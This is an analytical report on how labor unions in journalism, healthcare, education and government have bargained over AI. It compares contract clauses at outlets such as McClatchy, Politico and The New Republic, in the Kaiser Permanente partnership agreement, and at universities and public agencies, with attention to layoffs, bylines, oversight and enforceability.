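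**Jobs.** *The New Republic* and ABC News both rule out AI layoffs, but *The New Republic*'s clause covers much more. If a fact-checker retires, *The New Republic* may not give the job to AI. ABC's promise, as Columbia Journalism Review describes it, protects current employees, so ABC could leave the job empty and use AI instead. If a tenth of a staff of 100 left each year and AI replaced everyone who left, about 73 people would remain at the end of ABC's three-year contract, without any layoffs. The ABC journalists, who belong to the Writers Guild of America East, would get notice and could negotiate over the effects, but the layoff clause would not apply.

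Some contracts provide for transfers, training and larger severance payments when AI eliminates jobs, according to the NewsGuild. Politico's contract also includes extra severance for AI layoffs, Reiber reports.

**Disclosure.** Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and gaming sites, must label content if it uses AI to "create, curate, or modify" it, "in whole or in part". The rule applies to any publication that carries bylines of current or former bargaining unit members. The phrase "in whole or in part" makes it hard for the company to argue that it used too little AI to need a label. But "curate" could cover a homepage that an algorithm arranges, and "modify" could cover a grammar checker. If Ziff Davis labels everything, readers will soon stop noticing the labels.

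*The New Republic* lets employees use generative AI in editorial work, but AI "may not be used as a primary tool" for creating it. An arbitrator might struggle to apply this to a reporter who spends three days on interviews and then has a model write the article. The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026) reports that the Washington and Idaho contract requires union journalists to directly oversee any AI that does bargaining-unit work. Politico's clause is less specific, requiring only "human oversight", which a manager or a contractor could supply. The stricter version protects jobs as well as accuracy, because the company needs union members to do the checking.

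Writers at VTDigger, a Vermont news site, can withhold their names and raise ethical objections to AI in their work, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild Members Strike Contract Gold at VTDigger*. A right to object is weaker than a right to refuse, since an editor may hear the objection and use AI anyway. In April 2026, staff at EdSource, a California education news site, demanded much more control by asking that both the union and management approve any generative AI tool in the newsroom.

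At the other extreme, technology workers at *The New York Times* struck for eight days and won a committee that meets twice a year, if the union asks, to discuss generative AI. The committee can share information, but the clause doesn't require the company to act on it.

### Should the rules be in a contract at all?

Several publishers agree with much of what their journalists want but refuse to put it in a contract. *The New York Times* has an editorial principle against using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. Its journalists' union asked for the same requirement in the contract. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that in April 2026 management rejected or altered that proposal and most of the union's others on AI. Managers wanted flexibility as the technology changed. Tyson Evans, an executive at the investigative outlet ProPublica,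 similarly argued that a multiyear commitment was unwise because it was "just too soon" to know where AI tools would end up. ProPublica's staff had held a one-day strike that month, partly over AI.

This objection has some force against clauses that name particular tools or uses. An outlet that promised in 2023 never to publish AI translations might regret it now. The objection is much weaker against a requirement that a person review what the outlet publishes. That rule did not become obsolete between 2024 and 2026, and the *Times* evidently expects to keep following it. Signing would prevent the *Times* from changing the rule without the union's agreement, which is why the union wants a signature.

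McClatchy, which owns about 30 local newspapers, published AI guidelines on the *Miami Herald*'s website. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the *Idaho Statesman* and a union negotiator, didn't think they were necessarily terrible, but he told Columbia Journalism Review that "they can change it anytime they like" (*The Fight over AI at McClatchy*, 2026). The company took the guidelines down in April 2026.

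### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

In early 2026, McClatchy introduced the Content Scaling Agent (CSA), a tool that uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to turn a reporter's article into new ones. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, an editor pastes in the address of one or more published stories, picks up to five target audiences and chooses a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool can also write a bulleted summary, a video script, or an "explainer" with phrases chosen to attract traffic from Google. It cut one *Miami Herald* article about a supermarket chain's weighing scales from nearly 1,100 words to 212.

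*Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that journalists at the *Sacramento Bee* learned of McClatchy's AI tool when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own story. Many of the unions' contracts require the company to give notice, normally 30 days, before it introduces new technology. Unions at the *Herald*, the *Bee* and the *Kansas City Star* filed grievances in April, as did those in Idaho and Washington State. The notice clauses typically refer to a "major technological change", so McClatchy could reply that the tool is a minor one. Executives had described it to staff as "Grammarly on steroids". They had also told staff that journalists who embraced it would win and those who defied it would fall behind, which suggests that the change is fairly major.

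Bylines caused the sharpest conflict. In a meeting on March 17, Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, explained that the company would put reporters' names on CSA stories unless their contract let them refuse. Ten days later, more than 30 union members at the *Bee* refused in a letter to management, TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reported. The result was a rough natural experiment, in which one company used one tool under several contracts:

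| Newspaper in April 2026 | Position on bylines | Credit on CSA stories |
|---|---|---|
| *Centre Daily Times* | No union | "Reporting by" the reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| *Miami Herald* | Union | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| *Sacramento Bee* | Union; reporters used a contractual right to withhold their names | "Edited by" an editor, "produced with AI assistance" |

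Newspapers differ in many ways, so the table alone does not prove that the contracts caused the differences. Vetter's explanation nearly proves it, because Vetter cited the contract as the deciding factor. Reporters could exercise the byline right themselves, so it worked within days and without an arbitrator, unlike Politico's notice clause.

However, the right protects only the reporter's name. McClatchy owns the articles, and Vetter told staff that "we have every right to use their work". A *Bee* reporter who withholds a byline cannot stop the company from rewriting the story. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the *Bee*, had interviewed many families of people killed in traffic crashes and called it "revolting" that a chatbot might turn their accounts into five key takeaways. Preventing that would require a rule about which stories the company may feed to the tool.

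McClatchy had arguments on its side too. Vetter thought that a label such as "produced by AI" understated the reporting behind a story, and said that some reporters in Wichita and Raleigh had chosen to use their bylines after substantially reworking the tool's drafts. A reporter who has done that has a fair claim to the credit. Another executive gave a commercial reason, saying that reporters' names showed "authority" to Google. Reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* worried that if they withheld their names they would fall behind in page views, which managers track, and a right to withhold a byline is less useful if using it makes a reporter look unproductive.

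McClatchy's labor negotiator had assured the *Bee*'s union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", but Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reported errors in May.

### The new McClatchy contracts

The unions in Washington and Idaho were already negotiating a new contract when the tool arrived. In January 2026 McClatchy had returned a draft that crossed out a sentence requiring human direction and editorial review for any content that generative AI created. The company also suggested inserting "substantially" before "created". With that word, an editor could have skipped the review by arguing that the AI had only rearranged a reporter's paragraphs, which is roughly what the CSA does.

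The unions wanted to ban deepfakes, but worried that a broad ban would also stop a newspaper from showing a simulated flood or a reconstructed crime scene. Clark's solution was to limit the ban to images, video and audio that a reasonable viewer might mistake for real recordings.

After a year of talks, the journalists went on strike for one day on May 26, according to OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026). By June 30 they had ratified a contract. It bars the company from using AI to replace staff or reduce their pay or hours, and Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) lists a rule that AI cannot do members' work "without their direct control". The company also may not use AI to impersonate journalists, and it may not discipline them for a chatbot's mistakes. The rule on discipline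 matters for any journalist whose manager tells them to use the CSA.

The tool also led to a new union at the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, where all seven journalists asked for recognition after McClatchy put their bylines on AI-written stories, according to the NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. In August they ratified an agreement that lets them withhold their names from such stories without penalty.

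On September 10, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized workers at 17 publications. They made up about 40 percent of the company's NewsGuild members, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 22 union members, including Clark, little more than two months after they ratified a ban on replacing staff with AI.

Whether the layoffs broke that ban depends on why McClatchy made them and what it does next. The company told the Idaho union, in response to a formal information request, that an inability to pay wages was not the reason. That removes one alternative explanation but doesn't establish that AI was the cause. The union at the *Sacramento Bee* has a harder task because its contract says only that AI may not "directly" lead to layoffs. In Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future*, Lange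 said that the word leaves a lot of wiggle room. McClatchy could say that it cut jobs to save money and then used AI to cope with a smaller staff.

Clark told the same magazine that the Idaho union would go to arbitration very quickly if the company used AI to make up for the lost journalists. The union would have a strong case if, for example, the *Statesman* laid off its city council reporter and then had Claude summarize the council's minutes every week. But if the paper stopped covering the council and filled its website with AI-written lifestyle articles, neither a person nor an AI would be doing the reporter's old work, and the union would have to persuade an arbitrator that "replace" covers a change in what the company publishes.

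McClatchy's current plans look more like the second case. At a virtual town hall on November 6, executives told staff that paid digital subscribers had fallen 17 percent in a year and unique visitors 39 percent (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*). They said the traditional local news model was no longer viable and presented an AI-centered plan, Project Catalyst. The plan includes new lifestyle websites with AI-generated articles and sponsored content, according to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. As of early December 2026, no arbitrator's ruling on the CSA grievances appears to be public.

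## The Kaiser Permanente agreement on choosing and designing AI

Journalists at Politico and McClatchy had to respond to AI tools that their employers had already built or bought. In 2025 the health system Kaiser Permanente and a group of its unions, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, agreed that workers should take part earlier, ideally when someone first decides that a problem needs software. Kaiser insures 12.9 million people and treats them in its own hospitals and clinics. It has more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service workers.

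*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, an MIT report by Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), describes the agreement as the first broad attempt by a major healthcare employer to give workers a voice in every phase of AI decisions. That is a fair description of the agreement's aims, but few of its terms bind Kaiser to anything specific.

### Bargaining in partnership

Kaiser and its unions have a labor-management partnership, in which they work jointly on some of the organization's problems as well as bargaining over pay. It grew out of a period of strikes. *Healing Together*, by Kochan, Eaton and colleagues, recounts that leaders of 27 unions representing 55,000 workers came to a meeting in December 1995 prepared for a fight. The two sides decided to cooperate instead and set up the partnership in 1997.

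Partnership is useful for AI because it can cover subjects that an employer can often refuse to bargain over, such as which products it buys and how they are designed. Kaiser and its unions had long discussed matters beyond those the law required. The drawback is that this cooperation is voluntary. AFT Health Care's *Partnership in Flux* (2022) reports that relations deteriorated so badly in 2021 that the unions nearly went on strike.

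To negotiate over AI, the parties used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone argues over terms. The facilitators gave the example of two people who both demand the same orange and seem to be stuck until they find out that one wants the juice and the other wants the peel.

Kochan had given both sides a framework before the talks began. It gives workers a role in each of four phases of introducing a technology: defining the problem, designing the tool and the work around it, training people, and helping those whose jobs change. In February 2025 about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders met to prepare for the talks. Some of the workers there feared for their jobs, and some already used AI at work.

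A subgroup on AI, with 17 representatives from each side, then met six times between May and August, for two or three days at a time. Its members heard from a Kaiser surgeon about the introduction of surgical robots, and read about Duke Health, where AI tools stalled if frontline staff saw extra work and little benefit. Some small groups had ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot summarize the two sides' interests, and one group also asked for a poem about AI in healthcare.

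Kochan and colleagues had unusually good access. At least two of them attended each session they observed, and they compared notes at the end of the day. They could sit in on the unions' private meetings but not management's, so they had to infer some of what managers wanted. They also agreed to let Kaiser and the Alliance comment on a draft of the report.

The authors disclose these conditions, and their account of what people said seems reliable. Their judgment of the result is less independent, because the agreement draws on Kochan's framework and he has studied the partnership since it began. Their claim that traditional bargaining could not have produced the agreement may be right, but they can't establish it from a single case without a comparison.

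### What each side wanted and gave up

The unions' main demand was early involvement. In a June bargaining update, UFCW Local 324 (2025) told members that Kaiser had to involve workers in planning as well as implementation, without sacrificing jobs or quality. Managers agreed in principle to early involvement. The unions took "early" to mean when the problem is defined, but some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of planning for implementation, when Kaiser would usually have chosen the product already.

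The managers' reasons were that they wanted to adopt AI quickly, that some purchases involved confidential information, and that many different parts of Kaiser buy their own technology. The unions replied that late consultation causes delays too, and described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking the people who would use them.

One manager objected to putting the word "inception" in the contract, and the final text doesn't contain it. The manager argued that ideas and pilots start all over Kaiser, so a promise to involve workers at the inception of each one would lead to many grievances. That was probably true, but filing grievances is also how a union can enforce such a promise.

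The unions also asked repeatedly for an inventory of the AI that Kaiser already used. Managers answered that compiling one might not be feasible. If it isn't, Kaiser will have difficulty involving workers early, whatever the contract requires, because it can't consult them about tools that its own negotiators don't know about.

A third dispute concerned the right to override AI. Managers argued that the law already makes licensed professionals responsible for their decisions, so a nurse can reject a recommendation. The unions pointed out that many of their members have no license but still have knowledge that the software lacks. The two sides agreed on a sentence requiring that AI "complement clinical judgment and professional practice" and that people be able to check its output and step in "as appropriate". They added "professional practice" to cover employees outside clinical work. The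 sentence doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

The text that UNAC/UHCP, a large Alliance union of nurses and other health professionals, posted as *AI and Technology* (2025) shows signs of another compromise. According to a note beside the paragraph on ethical use, the words "hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action" will move to the list of topics for a new task force. The unions had wanted to know how AI affected these decisions, but instead got the right to raise the subject in the task force.

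Management accepted a new national task force on AI, although it had at first held that existing processes were good enough. Some managers told the researchers privately that they saw little value in the joint committees Kaiser already had. Management did not accept union seats on the committees that already made technology decisions, saying that these handled financial, confidential and specialized matters. The subgroup also considered giving AI to a joint task force on affordability, but decided that the task force's existing work would leave too little time for it.

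The unions seem to have conceded more on AI than management did. They could accept this because an older agreement already protected their members against layoffs.

### The task force and the unit-based teams

The new task force has ten members, five from each side, who are supposed to include senior union leaders and executives with experience in technology. It covers "national" initiatives, which the agreement defines as those affecting two or more of Kaiser's markets, or regions. It learns about planned AI projects, discusses problems with their introduction, identifies training needs and makes recommendations. The agreement calls it a "working body, not think tank or discussion forum", but most of these duties involve sharing information, discussing it or making recommendations.

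The agreement does not give the task force power to set AI strategy for the whole enterprise, although MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, a September 2026 summary, describes it as doing so. The agreement also has no procedure for breaking a tie between the task force's five union members and five managers. If they disagree about a tool, Kaiser can go ahead, subject to whatever notice and bargaining the local contracts and labor law require. The agreement expressly preserves those local duties.

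The other half of the structure is Kaiser's unit-based teams, which date from 2005 and number more than 3,500. Each team brings together frontline workers, managers and often doctors from one department to improve how the department runs. Under the agreement, the teams receive training in innovation and look for problems that AI might solve. Kaiser will also improve the database of team projects so that it records ideas as well as projects that already have a sponsor.

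The subgroup never settled who should connect the 3,500 teams to the ten-person task force. Regional partnership councils were the obvious candidates, but they were overloaded and varied widely by region. The agreement required the councils to assign someone to review the teams' ideas by April 1, 2026, and left the larger question to the task force. Kochan and colleagues consider this connection critical, since workers are unlikely to keep submitting ideas if nobody responds.

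The agreement mostly refers to earlier promises on jobs. The Employment and Income Security Agreement, one of the partnership's first achievements, protects workers against layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology, and it helped when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. Training is less settled. A joint trust fund pays for career development, but some subgroup members thought it too slow for people whose jobs AI might change quickly. The task force can recommend training for them but doesn't write the plans.

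### A tool for sorting patients' messages

Kochan and colleagues finished their report too early to follow an AI tool through this process, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose clerks at a Kaiser clinic in Colorado sort the messages patients send through its website. On Monday mornings, reports of worrying symptoms wait behind hundreds of requests for prescription refills. The clinic's unit-based team, which includes clerks, nurses, a manager and a doctor, thinks software could find the urgent messages first.

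The workers have defined the problem themselves, which is what the unions wanted. They enter their idea in the database, and a reviewer appointed by the regional council looks at it. The agreement doesn't set a deadline for the reviewer's reply or require Kaiser to spend any money. Kaiser might like the idea and look for a vendor.

At the next stage, design, the most important question is what happens when a clerk disagrees with the software. For example, the software might mark a message about "a bit of indigestion" as routine, while the clerk, who has dealt with this patient for years and knows that he never writes unless he is seriously ill, wants a nurse to call him at once. The agreement supports the clerk in general terms, since AI must complement professional practice and people should be able to intervene. But Kaiser could decide that only nurses may change a message's priority, and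 argue that this arrangement is "appropriate".

If the team takes part in the design, it can ask for a button that lets clerks move a message up. It could also ask for the more ambitious interface that Kochan and colleagues suggest, which would make workers explain their thinking so that they rely on the AI less and keep their skills. In their proposal, Kaiser could have a vendor build it even if the model is already finished. The subgroup discussed involving vendors, but the agreement doesn't mention them.

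The national task force has no automatic role so far, because the tool affects only Colorado. The task force may agree to review a large project in a single market, but managers hold half the seats and could presumably block a review. When Kaiser extends the tool to Georgia, it becomes a national initiative and the task force must hear about it. By then Kaiser may have signed a contract with the vendor and settled most of the design. The definition of "national" therefore tends to exclude pilots, which are the easiest projects to change.

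Next, the task force might recommend training for the clerks, and Kaiser might appoint some of them as "peer advisors", union members who learn a system first and help their colleagues. Kochan and colleagues recommend this because it worked well for electronic medical records.

Suppose the software also records how many messages each clerk handles in an hour. Kaiser must tell the union about new AI technology that it will use "for monitoring productivity and/or performance". Kaiser could argue that the requirement does not apply because it bought the tool to sort messages and the record is a by-product. That argument would be hard to believe if managers then discussed the numbers in a clerk's annual review.

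If the clinic needs fewer clerks, the layoff protections apply. The unions also wanted to keep representing people whose jobs change so much that they get new titles. The agreement addresses this by referring to an existing section on union security.

This example is favorable to the agreement because the idea came from the staff. If an executive had seen the same software at a trade fair and decided to buy it for every region, workers would first have been involved when the task force discussed planned rollouts. The executive would largely determine whether that discussion happened before or after the purchase.

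### What an arbitrator could enforce

Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement's opening statement of values, which covers care, employee voice and ethics, sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Some of the other terms are more definite:

| Term | Could an arbitrator enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Telling the union about AI that monitors workers | Yes, if the local contract provides for arbitration |
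| Protection against layoffs | Probably, under the older agreement |
| Setting up the task force within 120 days of ratification | Probably, since a breach would be obvious |
| Employee input throughout the life of a tool | Doubtful, since the stages are ones it "may include" |
| Human evaluation and the ability to intervene | Doubtful, because of "as appropriate" |
| Avoiding bias and upholding transparency | Doubtful without a more specific standard |
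| Following the task force's recommendations | No, since Kaiser hasn't promised to |

The monitoring term is the only one with its own rule on disputes, which must go through the local contract rather than the national agreement. It also requires the employer to inform the union "per local practice", so how much notice the union gets could depend on whether the hospital has always given a month's notice or just mentioned new software in a newsletter.

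After national talks broke down, Kaiser and the unions attached the AI agreement to each local contract. This might help the unions, because a local union can now argue that the whole text is part of a contract with its own grievance procedure. But there are 52 of these contracts, and different arbitrators could interpret the same sentence differently.

Most of the agreement therefore depends on cooperation. This may be reasonable, since an arbitrator can determine whether Kaiser sent a notice but would struggle to determine whether a manager listened to a clerk's idea with an open mind. However, it leaves the unions with little recourse if Kaiser stops cooperating.

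### Strikes and the first months

Cooperation soon came under strain. The subgroup finished its work on August 22, 2025, and the old contract expired on September 30 without a deal on pay. Alliance unions struck for five days in October. UNAC/UHCP struck for another four weeks early in 2026, and in February Kaiser withdrew from national bargaining and dealt with each local union separately. The unions eventually accepted the raise Kaiser had offered in October, 21.5 percent over four years.

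UNAC/UHCP's *Contracts & Bargaining* accuses Kaiser of trying to fundamentally weaken the national agreement. Both sides still kept the AI terms, which Kochan and colleagues see as a sign of shared commitment. It may also be a sign that the terms placed little burden on Kaiser.

Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced the ratification of all 52 contracts on April 16. The deadline for assigning people to review the teams' ideas had passed two weeks earlier because the negotiators set it when they still expected to finish in 2025. Counting from the announcement, Kaiser and the unions had until mid-July to meet about how to "reconstitute" the partnership and until mid-August to set up the task force.

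There is little public evidence of what has happened since. MIT Sloan reported in September that Kaiser was upgrading its database to make AI pilots visible across the organization. That would give the unions part of the inventory they asked for, covering at least the projects that start in the teams. The task force itself is responsible for arranging an evaluation of the agreement, but none appears to be public yet.

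Meanwhile, in The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), Kaiser nurses who answer patients' calls said that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. These tools show the sort of problem the agreement would have to solve, but they are not a fair test of it because it was only three months old.

### Nurses who want firmer limits

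Other unions at Kaiser have been more adversarial. The California Nurses Association (CNA), which is outside the Alliance, represents more than 25,000 Kaiser nurses. In April 2024 its members rallied in San Francisco and called on healthcare organizations to pause the introduction of AI, KQED reported. In March 2026 about 2,400 Kaiser therapists from another union struck for a day, partly over technology they said was replacing licensed clinicians, and about 23,000 nurses joined them in sympathy, according to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*.

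CNA began negotiating its own Kaiser contract in 2026 and picketed 22 facilities on September 1. It wants protection against what its national affiliate, National Nurses United, called "untested and unregulated" AI (*Kaiser nurses to hold informational pickets at 22 California hospitals*). The union also supported a state bill, AB 2575, whose sponsor said it would leave the final decision to nurses. The legislature sent the bill to the governor, who had until September 30 to sign or veto it (National Nurses United, 2026).

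The contract that CNA won from the University of California in November 2025 gives some idea of what the union might seek at Kaiser. According to National Nurses United's summary, *UC nurses ratify new four-year contract*, patient safety and nurses' professional judgment must guide all decisions about "floating", which means sending nurses to fill gaps away from their usual place of work. The summary doesn't mention AI here, but the clause should still restrict it. If scheduling software calculates that a cancer nurse could cover a shift in intensive care, and the nurse considers this unsafe, the hospital can't simply rely on the calculation. However, the word "guide" lets the hospital argue that it considered the nurse's opinion and disagreed.

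The same contract gives nurses a central role in "selecting, designing, and validating new technology", the Daily Bruin (2025) reports. So CNA wants participation as well as limits, and a nurse on the September picket lines asked for both. The contract differs more clearly from the Alliance's approach in enforcement. The text published by the University of California (2026) provides for binding arbitration of alleged violations, but excludes its opening statement of shared values from arbitration. Kaiser's statement of values has no such exclusion, which gives the Alliance unions at least some room to try taking it to arbitration.

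Arbitration has limits here too. An arbitrator under the University of California contract may restore only the pay, benefits or rights that a nurse has lost. This could include restoring nurses' role in choosing a tool, but it is less clear that the arbitrator could make a hospital switch off a tool it chose without them.

The case for firm limits is strongest when relations are bad, as they were at Kaiser in early 2026, because a nurse who has the right to refuse an unsafe recommendation doesn't need a committee's goodwill. However, a right to use professional judgment covers only the decisions that reach a professional. If software determines which patients speak to a nurse, the patients it screens out never benefit from the nurse's judgment, and a clerk who notices that a patient was wrongly screened out may have no professional license to cite in objecting. Someone has to raise that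 problem while Kaiser is still deciding what the software should do, and the Alliance agreement at least gives workers a place to raise it.

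## Agreements in schools, universities and government

Kaiser's unions could strike for a better contract, and several did. Many public employees are legally barred from striking, and some cannot have a union contract at all, depending on their state, province or country. North Carolina law voids any contract between a public employer and a union. New York law lets public employees bargain but forbids them to strike, and strikers lose two days' pay for each day they stay out. The same law helps a union that has already won a clause, because the employer must normally keep following an expired contract until the two sides sign a new one.

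Public employers also make public policy, and courts are wary of letting them settle it in union negotiations. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Ridgefield Park* (1978) that public employers in the state may not bargain over government policy even if they want to, although a private company may agree to clauses on subjects it isn't required to bargain over. The rule has a democratic purpose. If a benefits agency and its clerks' union agreed on how software should screen applications, the applicants would have no part in the talks, whereas they can at least vote for the politicians who oversee the agency. But the rule also makes it harder for the clerks to specify how the software treats applicants, even if they know its mistakes best.

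### Who teaches, and who keeps a job

The Professional Staff Congress represents faculty and professional staff at the City University of New York (CUNY). Its president, James Davis, wanted the university to commit to human instruction in every scheduled class, according to NEA News' *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*. The union got that commitment. The clause, which the American Federation of Teachers reprints in a toolkit for its affiliates (AFT, 2026), requires the instructor of record for every course, "regardless of modality", to be "in an Instructional Staff title".

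The clause doesn't mention AI. It works because only a person can hold a staff title, so it needs no definition of AI that might become outdated. A breach would also be easy to prove, since anyone could look up who was listed as teaching the course. The contract runs to 2027, and New York's rule on expired contracts should keep the clause in force after that if the parties are still negotiating a new one.

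However, the clause doesn't specify how much of the teaching the instructor has to do. Suppose CUNY put 1,500 students in an online statistics course with one lecturer, and had a language model answer their questions and grade their work. The course would have a human instructor of record, so the union would have to object under some other part of the contract, such as its workload rules. The clause also doesn't cover advisers, lab staff and others who work outside the classroom. The union tried to protect them and failed in 2025. Davis suspects that administrators want to put them out of work, and promises to return to the subject.

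Other education unions have bargained directly over layoffs. Their clauses look alike, but they require different links between AI and the lost job:

| Employer | What it may not do | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Illinois University (2026) | Eliminate union positions through layoffs, or reduce the appointment level | "a direct result" of using generative AI |
| St. Paul public schools, Minnesota (2025) | Eliminate bargaining unit members | "an immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting generative AI |
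| Rowan College, New Jersey | Replace, displace or reduce any member's base workload | AI must not "cause" it |
| Rowan College, New Jersey | Reduce the number of unit members | "based solely upon" the use of AI |

Suppose a college employs ten writing tutors. Its state funding falls, it buys an AI tutoring program, and it lays off four tutors. It admits that it would have laid off only two without the program.

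Under Eastern Illinois' wording, the union could argue that the other two layoffs were a direct result of the program. The college would answer that the direct cause was the budget and that the program only made the cuts bearable. The *Sacramento Bee*'s journalists face the same difficulty with the word "directly". St. Paul's wording is somewhat better for the tutors, because a college that buys a tutoring program in the spring can foresee needing fewer tutors in the fall. But if the college waited a year before laying anyone off, the layoffs might no longer be an "immediate" result.

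Rowan's first sentence is the strongest of all, since AI would only have to be one of the causes. Its last sentence may undo much of that strength, and the union might have been better off without it. The college could argue that the last sentence is the one that applies to layoffs, and that these layoffs did not result "solely" from AI because the budget had fallen too. As a public college in New Jersey, Rowan might also argue that staffing levels are a matter of policy that it had no power to bargain over, though it would look bad disputing a contract it had signed.

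Eastern Illinois' clause, like ABC News' promise to its journalists, covers only layoffs, so the university could probably leave vacant jobs unfilled and give the work to AI. Rowan's clause comes closest to preventing this because it bars reducing the number of members as well as dismissing current ones, but only if AI is the sole reason.

### Evaluation, voices and professional judgment

The St. Paul contract also limits AI in personnel decisions. The district may not discipline an educator, transfer one involuntarily or give a bad evaluation "solely on the basis of AI-generated data, metrics, or analytics". This would protect a teacher from a program that scored recordings of lessons and automatically put the lowest scorers on probation. It would do much less if a principal read the score, watched ten minutes of one lesson and agreed with the score, because the visit would count as a second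 basis for the evaluation even if the principal had already decided. To cover this case, the teachers' union would need a rule requiring the principal to judge the lesson before seeing the score, or allowing the teacher to see and challenge the data.

According to AFT, a 2025 to 2029 contract with LEO-GLAM, a union of librarians, archivists and museum staff at the University of Michigan, lets employees decide on the appropriate use of AI to assist them, based on their professional judgment. That is more control than VTDigger's journalists or the screenwriters won. A Michigan archivist who distrusts a cataloging program can presumably decline to use it. But the clause covers AI that assists employees, so the university could argue that it doesn't apply to a program that catalogs a collection without an archivist.

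The Michigan contract also forbids the university to reproduce an employee's voice or likeness synthetically "for any use without the Employee's written consent". This is simpler than the actors' rules on digital replicas and has none of their exceptions, but it also doesn't require the university to describe the planned use, pay for it or ask again when the use changes. A librarian could therefore sign one broad form and lose most of the protection. The ban covers a person's voice and appearance, but not their knowledge. If the university trained a chatbot on a librarian's research guides and gave it a generic voice, the librarian would have to rely on the rules about who owns the guides.

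### Committees, and a duty to discuss

Many education contracts set up a committee instead of limiting AI directly. At Oregon State University, the committee on generative AI has at least six members, half from each side, and has to meet only once a year. At Miami University in Ohio, the librarians' contract lets a labor-management committee propose guidelines on particular tools, which the university "may also consider".

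The Heartland Faculty Association's 2025 agreement is more useful. Its committee must review proposed AI tools and policies for teaching and grading, and it can require the college to disclose vendor contracts and each tool's intended functions, data collection protocols and likely effects on faculty and students. A contract could show, for example, whether the vendor may train its model on students' essays. The college can still ignore the committee's recommendations.

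Even weak wording can work, as it did for the faculty union at the Community Colleges of Spokane. Its contract requires both sides to "engage in discussions surrounding AI going forward". When the learning management system (the software that hosts course materials and assignments) gained new AI features, staff left them off because the parties had not discussed them. Jason Eggerman, the union's president, told NEA News that the contract was "already protecting us from administrators unilaterally turning stuff on". His account suggests that the clause worked because the people who controlled the settings took it seriously, whereas managers at Politico ignored a much stronger duty. The quoted line also does not appear to stop the Spokane colleges from turning the features on once they have held a discussion.

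*Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, by Kresge, Rader and colleagues, sets out a faculty bargaining wish list that includes an elected board of faculty, staff and students with a veto over educational technology. That would give students a vote, which no ordinary contract does. But most of the existing contract clauses collected in the guide provide only for recommendations. Pennsylvania's state government also has a labor-management group on generative AI. Unless an agreement gives such a group the power to make decisions, the state can hear its advice and go ahead anyway.

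Some of the strongest clauses in the guide come from US federal agencies, even though the federal labor statute lets an agency choose whether to bargain over the technology its employees work with. The agency must still bargain over procedures and over arrangements for employees harmed by a change. An agreement with the air traffic controllers' union covers software called the Spacing Efficiency Tool. A joint workgroup makes decisions "collaboratively" and oversees the development, testing, deployment and evaluation of the tool and its future versions. Unlike Kaiser's task force, the workgroup helps decide what the software does. Local union representatives get the same access to the program as managers. The agreement applies whether or not the tool counts as AI.

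A contract with the aviation safety specialists' union makes any written agreement reached by its joint workgroups "binding on both Parties". The administrative law judges' union, whose members decide cases such as disability claims, has a committee that reviews the efficacy and appropriate use of technology. The committee would be a natural place to object to a program that drafted decisions, but it can only make recommendations.

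### Administrative staff in Toronto

In the fall of 2026, more than 6,100 staff at the University of Toronto, including academic advisers, program coordinators and IT workers, came within hours of a strike. The university had announced it would save $20 million by not replacing employees who left, and their union, United Steelworkers Local 1998, made job security its main issue. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that AI became a bigger issue as the summer went on.

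The new contract includes a letter of intent on AI, one of the first in Canada. It recognizes a need to protect employees' data, to have humans review employment decisions, to offer training and to monitor how AI affects administrative work. Wexler reports that it contains no "outright protections". Feyisama Adara, one of the union's negotiators, called it "the first point on the board". An arbitrator could perhaps enforce a promise to offer training, but would struggle to find a breach when the letter only recognizes a need for it. The monitoring provision may prove the most valuable part, because if chatbots take over the work of advisers who leave, the union will at least have evidence for the next negotiation.

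### What Canadian public employees are asking for

Elsewhere in Canada, public employees have mostly proposed AI clauses without winning them. Employers in British Columbia have been "flat out refusing to bargain AI language", according to Crystal Braunwarth of the provincial labor federation, quoted in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026). The federation has heard this from unions of teachers and health workers, among others. Employers say that nobody knows what AI is yet and that it is moving too fast. In St. Paul, the school district wanted to revisit the subject in five years.

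Publishers made the same objection to newsroom clauses. It is no stronger here, because a rule that a person must make any decision to fire someone doesn't depend on which model the employer buys.

The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), a large union of federal employees, tells members that Article 24 of its federal contracts requires at least 180 days' written notice and meaningful consultation before a technological change that affects their jobs. That is three times Politico's notice period. Because the article requires only notice and consultation, the government may go ahead even if the union objects. The article is also narrower than PSAC's summary suggests, since it applies only to changes that significantly affect employment status or working conditions. The department that administers federal benefits already uses software to triage files automatically, and its managers could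 describe this as a minor change if clerks still handled the same files in a different order.

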